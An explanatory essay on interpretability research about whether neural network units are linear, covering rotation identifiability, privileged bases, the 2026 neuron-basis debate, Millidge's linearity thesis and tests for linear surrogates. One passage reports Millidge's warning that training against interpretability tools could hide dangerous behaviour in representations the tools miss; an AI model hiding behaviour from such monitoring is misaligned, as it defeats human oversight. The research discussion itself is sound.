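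Unlike a linear unit, a ReLU unit whose kink lies inside the domain leaves a crease in the function. Unless another unit cancels that crease, anyone who knows the function can determine the direction of the unit's weights. The sign can remain ambiguous. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a unit that switches on for positive z can be replaced by one that switches on for negative z if the linear units can supply the extra z.

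With GELU units, the two networks in the example would agree only approximately. At (1, 0), the original would output 10.94 and the rotated version 11.15. The remaining curvature distinguishes the two sets of axes, but only through small differences in the output.

### What could make one set of axes special

The units may become nonlinear on other inputs. At (−3, 0), the first units of the original and rotated networks are both off, and the networks' outputs differ. The original units have kinks at x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −2, while the rotated units have kinks along diagonal lines. If inputs beyond those lines ever occur, the claim that "unit 1 reads x₁" can be tested. But this reply makes a unit's meaning depend on inputs that were excluded from the evidence for its linearity.

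Training can also favour particular axes, though not every form of weight decay does. The common form penalises the sum of squared weights. It can discourage stretched or skewed versions of the weights, but not rotated ones, because rotation leaves the sum unchanged, as the table shows. An L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute weights, which rotation can change. In the example, that sum is 6 for the original network and 7.07 for the rotated one, so the penalty favours the original. The L1 penalty that produced Serra and colleagues' stable units may therefore also have influenced which directions those units respond to.

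The optimiser matters in a similar way. For linear units, plain gradient descent from a rotated starting point leads to a rotated solution, so it does not favour any particular axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its result depends on the axes. A unit's kink may also have been within the range of the data earlier in training, and the unit may have kept its direction after the kink moved away. In all these cases, the axes contain information about training that the final function does not.

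Finally, ablating a unit measures how much its direction matters but doesn't show that the direction is special. Holding unit 1 at its average lowers the output at (1, 0) by 3 in the original network and by 2 in the rotated one, so anyone editing one of these networks needs the right number for that network. But in the original network, removing the variation along the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight also lowers the output by exactly 2.

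Setting a linear unit to zero is even harder to interpret. Raising unit 1's bias from 2 to 3 and lowering the output bias by 3 doesn't change the network's output anywhere in the domain, but setting the unit to zero at (1, 0) would then lower the output by 12 instead of 9. Holding the unit at its average avoids this problem.

To test whether the axes of near-linear units are special, one could rotate them at random, adjust the biases, and check that the model's outputs barely change. If the original units were easier to describe than the rotated ones, training would have aligned the original units with something meaningful.

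### Privileged bases

*Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic (Elhage, Hume and colleagues), uses the same argument to explain why some parts of a transformer have natural axes and others don't. If only linear operations surround a representation, an invertible matrix M can be inserted before it and M⁻¹ after it without changing the network's output. The paper lists token embeddings, the residual stream and attention vectors as examples. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately rules this out, because applying it in rotated coordinates gives a different result. The paper therefore says that the outputs of MLP units have a privileged basis, which makes it plausible that features line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it.

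The nonlinearity makes the directions of individual units privileged, so this privilege should weaken as the units approach linearity on the data. In a group of always-on units, the individual units are no more natural as axes than the coordinates of the residual stream, at least for the function the group computes on those inputs. GELU units on a nearly straight part of their curve are an intermediate case.

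Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a different nonlinearity would align features with units more strongly. They replaced the activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU),

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z),

where softmax turns the layer's pre-activations into positive weights that sum to 1. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector concentrated in one unit, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

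In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of the units in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect it did so partly by rescaling features that were spread thinly over many units and remained hard to interpret. The results support the idea that the nonlinearity affects how features align with units, but they don't show whether the 40% of SoLU units without a clear explanation were more linear than the rest.

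### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this shift was premature. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour. The task was subject–verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" instead of "has".

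Arora and colleagues scored each component's contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring components, and held the others at their average values. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. Circuits made from the outputs of MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. With an improved scoring method, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, comparable to the results with sparse autoencoder features. They found similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models.

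The scoring method closely resembles Golden's, but it freezes only the gate factor within Swish. A gated unit therefore remains a product of two linear functions of its input, and the method halves the derivative at each such multiplication. As the x₁x₂ example showed, this equal split is one of many that add up to the correct total. But Arora and colleagues use the scores only to choose neurons, and they test that choice by ablation in the original model, so their result doesn't depend on whether the split is right.

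Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains why unit outputs give smaller circuits than residual coordinates, but other explanations are possible. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP units per layer but only 4,096 residual coordinates, and the top-scoring residual coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers while the top-scoring units were spread through the model. Randomly rotating the unit outputs within each layer would keep both the number of components and the layer the same.

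They also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Across 50 such questions, scaling just one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

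This is strong evidence that the neuron affects the answer, but not that its nonlinearity does. Scaling changes a unit's output after the activation function, so it adds a multiple of the unit's output vector to the residual stream whether or not the unit is linear. Replacing the neuron's output with its best linear fit would test whether the nonlinearity matters. If the model still answered correctly, the neuron's contribution to the answer could be linear.

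Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

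Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In his view, a well-known image neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. If he is right, much of the apparent mixing of concepts came from describing neurons poorly.

Critics doubt that these descriptions are complete. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, accepts that neurons may be easier to interpret than people thought. But he expects language models to spread computations over many neurons, mainly because the models seem to perform more independent computations,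 such as looking up facts, than they have neurons. He also worries that the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation of what it does. Some of the essay's experiments retrained a layer down to ten neurons, which he thinks is too few to test whether features share neurons, because sharing works well only in large layers.

Neither side's main evidence separates linear from nonlinear units. Arora and colleagues compare types of component, and Cammarata's published figures are grouped by how many jobs a neuron has. The distinction matters to both arguments. A group of k linear units can carry at most k independent quantities and can't by itself detect that two conditions hold at once, so the extra computations Heimersheim has in mind need nonlinear units. A high share of readable neurons would support the nonlinearity explanation only if the readable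 neurons were mostly nonlinear. If near-linear neurons were equally readable, the cause would have to come from training.

### High activations are a small part of the evidence

Evidence from image models supports Heimersheim's worry about top-activating examples. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron (here, a whole channel) of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the loss and accuracy changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting from the images that activated the neuron most.

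| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 0.2% is 100 images, the number that one popular labelling method examines. Another method uses only 15, which account for 0.26% of the average neuron's effect. A description based on these images can be accurate and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

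A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its high ones. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. These "linear explanations" are linear in the estimated probabilities that the concepts are present, so they can describe a neuron well even if it isn't linear in its own inputs.

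The problem is worse for a linear unit, which has no threshold to separate "on" from "off". Suppose that a unit's effect is proportional to its output and that its pre-activation is normally distributed. For a ReLU unit with a mean pre-activation of zero, the top 10% of inputs account for 44% of the total effect. If the mean is instead two standard deviations above zero, so that the unit is almost always on, the top 10% account for only 19%. An input that pushes such a unit well below its average is as informative as one that pushes it equally far above, but a list of top activations includes only the high end.

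### Gated units have more than one operating range

The identifiability argument also applies to SwiGLU units, which output Swish(w·x) × (v·x), if their gates Swish(w·x) stay nearly constant. A matrix M can then mix their v weights and output weights, as it can for always-on ReLU units.

This affects attempts to classify units by their weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare the directions each unit reads with the direction it writes to the residual stream. An enrichment unit adds more of what it detects, a depletion unit removes it, and an orthogonal-output unit writes something unrelated. The full scheme has six classes because a gated unit reads two directions. Across 12 models, units tended towards enrichment in early and middle layers and towards depletion in later ones.

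For linear units, these labels depend on the choice of axes. Suppose one unit reads x₁ and adds x₁ to the stream, and another reads x₂ and subtracts x₂. The first is an enrichment unit and the second a depletion unit. After a 45-degree rotation, one unit reads (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and writes along (1, −1)/√2, which is perpendicular to the direction it reads. The other unit's output is also perpendicular to its input direction, so both are now orthogonal-output units, although the pair still computes the same function. The rotation changes each unit's dot product between input and output weights but not the sum of these dot products, which is zero here. A trend across a layer may therefore be more meaningful than the label of any one near-linear unit.

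Most gated units are probably not that simple. For their later tool, *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded the units of OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and grouped each unit's activations by the signs of the gate's pre-activation w·x and the other factor v·x, which gives four combinations. One unit in the last layer writes in the direction of the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, its w·x is positive and its v·x is negative, so it subtracts "again". The strongest of these activations tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

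The unit's role is clearest when both values are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so the product of the two factors is positive and the unit adds "again". The strongest examples include the word "once", after which "again" is likely. With ReLU as the gate, the output would be zero on all these tokens. A linear map that fixes the gate at a typical positive value would do worse, because it would subtract "again" where the unit adds it.

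## Is the linearity in the network or in the way it is measured?

Researchers who take linear behaviour as a sign of simple structure have evidence from far more than single units. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge lists 15 pieces of evidence, mostly cases in which a simple linear operation on a network works surprisingly well. He argues that if networks are nearly linear inside, anyone who finds the right directions could measure, amplify or remove whatever a network represents. He calls the post "pretty speculative", and adds in a footnote that the function a network computes can't be linear as a whole, because the network would then be an inefficient form of linear regression.

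### What is linear in Millidge's evidence?

His examples fall into three groups.

| What behaves linearly | Examples |
|---|---|
| Activations: a property corresponds to a direction | Linear classifiers, called probes, detect properties such as whether a statement is true. Erasing a few directions can remove a concept. |
| Weights: adding or averaging them gives a working network | Averaging saved copies from one training run improves performance. The weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs can be added together. |
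| Later layers: adding a vector to the activations has roughly the expected effect | Moving along a "sunglasses" direction in an image generator puts sunglasses on a face. |

The results on weights don't show whether units are linear in their inputs. For example, two networks with two ReLU units each can compute a·|x| and b·|x|. Averaging their output weights gives exactly the average of the two functions, even though |x| has no linear part when x is centred on zero. A commenter on the post made the same point with a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in a and b but not in x and y.

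The results on activations show that a network stores properties along directions, but not how it computed them. Suppose a layer receives two features, s₁ and s₂, each 0 or 1, and computes whether exactly one of them is present (XOR):

t = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) − 2·ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1).

If the layer represents t along its own direction, a linear probe can read t without error. But if the four combinations of s₁ and s₂ are equally common, the best linear fit to t from s₁ and s₂ is the constant ½, so the linear share of t is zero. The linear share of s₁ AND s₂ is 67%.

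Researchers who work with linear representations usually distinguish how features depend on the input from how activations encode them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes features as "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", and only the step from features to activations as linear. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also assumes that layers encode features as directions, but notes that the input patterns behind them are often highly nonlinear.

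Even if two features are linearly readable, their AND and OR may not be. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of linear representation. In the weaker kind, a threshold can separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, while in the stronger kind, a linear formula recovers the feature's value to within a small error on every input. Two MLP units are enough to make the AND and OR linearly readable if the features are represented in the stronger way, but this isn't guaranteed if they are represented only in the weaker way.

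Some features also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving an activation around the circle changed the model's output predictably. A circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes can read a position on it. But suppose a day has angle a and the number of days to add has angle b. One coordinate of the answer is

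cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

which multiplies the coordinates of one circle by those of the other. The representation is linear and the computation isn't.

Only the third group of examples concerns how a network computes. Millidge says in his replies to comments that he means this kind of linearity. In his account, a nonlinear encoder turns the input into activations and a nonlinear decoder turns them into the output, but adding or scaling the activations has a matching effect on the meaning of the output. He guesses that networks' feature representations are about 90% linear, though he calls the number completely uncalibrated. This version of his thesis could be true even if no single unit were close to linear, because all the nonlinear units could belong to the encoder and decoder.

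### Possible causes and objections

Millidge suggests six reasons why networks might appear linear. Concepts in the world may naturally combine by addition, training may favour simple functions, and linear representations may generalise better. ReLU and GELU are nearly linear, and very wide networks may change so little during training that a linear expansion in the weights describes them well. Finally, people may notice only the linear structure. Millidge calls this last possibility the "failure case" for his argument, and warns that training a model against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools don't detect.

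The explanation based on activation functions doesn't require learning, since untrained ReLU units can already have a high linear share. The explanation based on width concerns linearity in the weights. One commenter cited evidence that the neural tangent kernels of realistic networks keep changing during training, and Millidge agreed that the width explanation is wrong in its specifics.

Another commenter proposed a cause based on interference. A component that reads a feature of strength s also picks up some interference e from features with overlapping directions. If the component's response is linear, the interference adds the same error whatever the value of s. If the response is quadratic, it equals

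(s + e)² = s² + 2se + e²,

so the error grows with s. This would favour linear representations, though the commenter didn't have a proof.

The bluntest commenter called the evidence a "big non sequitur" and said the claim could easily be tested by measuring f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) and f(kx) − k·f(x) on real data. But these measurements test the map from input to output, which Millidge agrees is nonlinear. Scaling is also a poor test because any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x) exactly for positive k, however nonlinear it is otherwise. A better test of his claim would add two feature vectors to the activations, separately and together, and check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

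One of the other commenters cited work on erasing concepts, in which a nonlinear method removed part of a concept's encoding but other nonlinear methods could still recover it. Another had failed to train a plain network to memorise the XOR of five bits, and took this as a sign that networks learn best when they stay close to linear. Five ReLU units can compute that function exactly, so the failure came from training, but the commenter didn't describe the setup.

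One commenter suspected that researchers find linear structure because linear algebra is the tool they know best. Millidge describes a similar failure case himself, and further experiments with linear tools can't easily rule it out. Another commenter asked whether anyone had tried applying ReLUs to only some of a network's outputs. Cho and colleagues had done almost that in 2022, though only with retraining.

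### Linear in what?

Some arguments for linearity start from the transformer's architecture. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers often call the stream linear and use this to justify the logit lens and steering. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asks what the stream is supposed to be a linear function of.

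The residual stream is the sum of earlier layers' contributions, so it is linear in them. But Hewitt points out that this is true of any network. Even without residual connections, the current activations are a weighted sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the most recent and 0 on the rest.

Predicting the effect of steering requires knowing that adding a vector v at one layer changes the stream at later layers by v, or by some simple function of v. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because each later layer computes its contribution from the altered stream. For example, suppose the stream has a single value h = 0.5 and a later layer adds ReLU(h − 1), which is zero. The final value is the sum of these two terms. Adding 0.4 to h raises the sum by 0.4, but adding 1 raises it by 1.5, because the later layer then contributes 0.5.

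Hewitt attributes most of this effect to the MLP layers and normalisation steps, and some to attention, which can start reading other positions differently. The activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large are an extreme example.

He also rejects the idea that layers write to the stream linearly. In his formula for an MLP layer, a normalisation step follows the output weights, so the layer's contribution isn't even linear in its units' outputs. This doesn't apply to designs such as GPT-2's, which normalise the layer's input instead. There, the layer's contribution is a linear combination of the vectors its units write, but the units' outputs are still nonlinear functions of the stream.

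Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works to some extent, though his note isn't about the linear representation hypothesis. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use information additively. If so, the linearity is a result of training, and researchers have to demonstrate it for each method, for instance by showing that steering works better than prompting. He takes for granted only that the scores for possible next tokens, before the softmax turns them into probabilities, are a linear function of the last layer.

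### Accurate on familiar data, wrong on new data

One of Millidge's commenters guessed that networks might be mostly linear on familiar inputs and strongly nonlinear on others. If this is right, a linear approximation could pass every test on familiar data and still predict poorly what the network does on unfamiliar data.

Simplified models can fail in this way. For *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict which closing bracket came next. In the second layer, attention finds the matching opening bracket by comparing 32-dimensional vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues projected these vectors onto the few directions that best captured them in 1,000 training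 sequences.

The simplified model, with four dimensions left, matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On nesting deeper than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

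The simplified vectors seem to capture whether the nesting depth is odd or even but lose finer differences between depths. Those differences account for less of the variance and may rarely matter for familiar patterns. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the projection on more varied data might help in some cases, but it could still miss important features that are only weakly represented.

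A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by putting all its attention on the best-matching bracket, which required no fitting to data. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. They reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time from 64 to 16 dimensions and tested the models on text the models had predicted correctly before the change. When they simplified a head that appeared to copy words from earlier in the code, the model still made its original prediction on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen in training. They found no such gap on more deeply nested Java code, or in one of two tests on a task of turning instructions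 into commands.

Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified attention rather than MLP units, so their results apply to linear surrogates only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. Researchers also fit surrogates to a sample of data, and least squares gives little weight to directions in which the data vary little.

A replacement can also compute the right outputs by the wrong method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. About 5% of the training data was a single repeated point, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this point and produced the whole output at once, although the original layer computes each coordinate separately.

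The Jacobians at the repeated point showed that each output of the original depends only on its own input, while the transcoder's outputs depend on all three. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training largely removed the memorised feature. Olah presents the work as very preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a small logical network, where a transcoder that can write to several later layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

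### A unit that switches off on 1% of inputs

A single unit is enough to show how a linear fit can score well and miss the main point. Let

h = ReLU(x + 2 − 6t),

where x is standard normal and t is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of x. For example, t might mark passages of computer code in ordinary text. When t = 0, the pre-activation averages 2 and the unit passes x on almost unchanged. When t = 1, the average is −4, and the output is zero unless x exceeds 4, which happens about once in 30,000 times.

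Because x and t are independent, least squares finds their coefficients separately. The coefficient of x is the average slope, 0.99 × 0.977 = 0.967. The coefficient of t is the difference between the average outputs with and without t, which is −2.008. The fit is therefore

h ≈ 2.008 + 0.967x − 2.008t.

The linear part accounts for a variance of 0.936 through x and 0.040 through t, out of a total of 0.991, or 98.5%.

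| x | t | Unit's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.93 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.97 |

When t = 1, the fit is right on average but has a slope of 0.97 in x, although the true slope is almost zero. It also predicts negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce. The unit passes x on unless t = 1, but the fit adds separate effects of x and t. Making t = 1 rarer raises the linear share, which reaches 99.4% when t = 1 on only 0.1% of inputs.

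### Checks that tell the two readings apart

Linearity that the network learned should exceed what random weights produce and should hold when the inputs change. The switching unit meets neither condition. Its pre-activation has a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 1.16. A unit with random weights and a normally distributed pre-activation of the same mean and standard deviation would have a linear share of 98.7%, so the switching unit's 98.5% is not evidence of learned linearity.

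Other measures also need to be compared on trained and random networks. Sparse autoencoders often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) recommends making this comparison routine for them.

It also helps to measure the loss, but the average can hide a rare failure. Suppose that replacing the unit with its linear fit raises the loss by 2 when t = 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The average increase is only 0.02, about the same as for replacing a middle MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium in Balogh's experiments. It is therefore worth reporting the increase on each input as well as the average.

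Interventions should cover the unit's whole range and change several inputs together. Starting from x = 0 and t = 0, raising either x or t alone to 1 gives nearly the output that the fit predicts, but raising both gives 0 when the fit predicts 0.97. If t can take values between 0 and 1, partial changes also reveal the switch. At x = 0, the unit is already off when t reaches ⅓, but the fit predicts 1.34 there. Comparing slopes at real inputs, as Olah did with Jacobians, would also expose the error, as long as the sample includes inputs with t = 1.

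Testing on new data is most useful when the data include conditions that were rare or absent in the original data. If t = 1 on half of the new inputs, the original fit explains only 68% of the variance. Fitting a new linear map to these inputs raises this to 84%, because the old coefficients are wrong for the new data. No linear map of x and t can explain the remaining 16%. It also helps to choose data on which the original network performs well, as Friedman and colleagues did with new bracket patterns. Otherwise, a mismatch might only mean that the network and its surrogate fail in different ways.

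Linear probes need this test as well. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an argument by Marks about a probe trained to detect a feature v₁ using only data in which v₂ is absent. The probe could learn either v₁ or v₁ XOR v₂, because the two are identical on that data and differ only when v₂ is present. In the paper's toy network, reading the XOR takes larger weights, up to 13.3 compared with 4 for v₁. Ordinary regularisation would therefore favour v₁, which could explain why probes often still work on new data.

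The inputs with the largest errors can point to the mechanism the fit is missing. In the switching unit, the 1% of inputs with t = 1 account for 64% of the squared error. They also make up 56% of the inputs where the fit is off by more than 0.5, so sorting the inputs by error would soon reveal the pattern. But a pattern found among the worst errors also has to hold on fresh data. Balogh's idea that function words need the nonlinearity seemed plausible, but when he tested it on individual tokens, it predicted poorly how much the replacement hurt performance.
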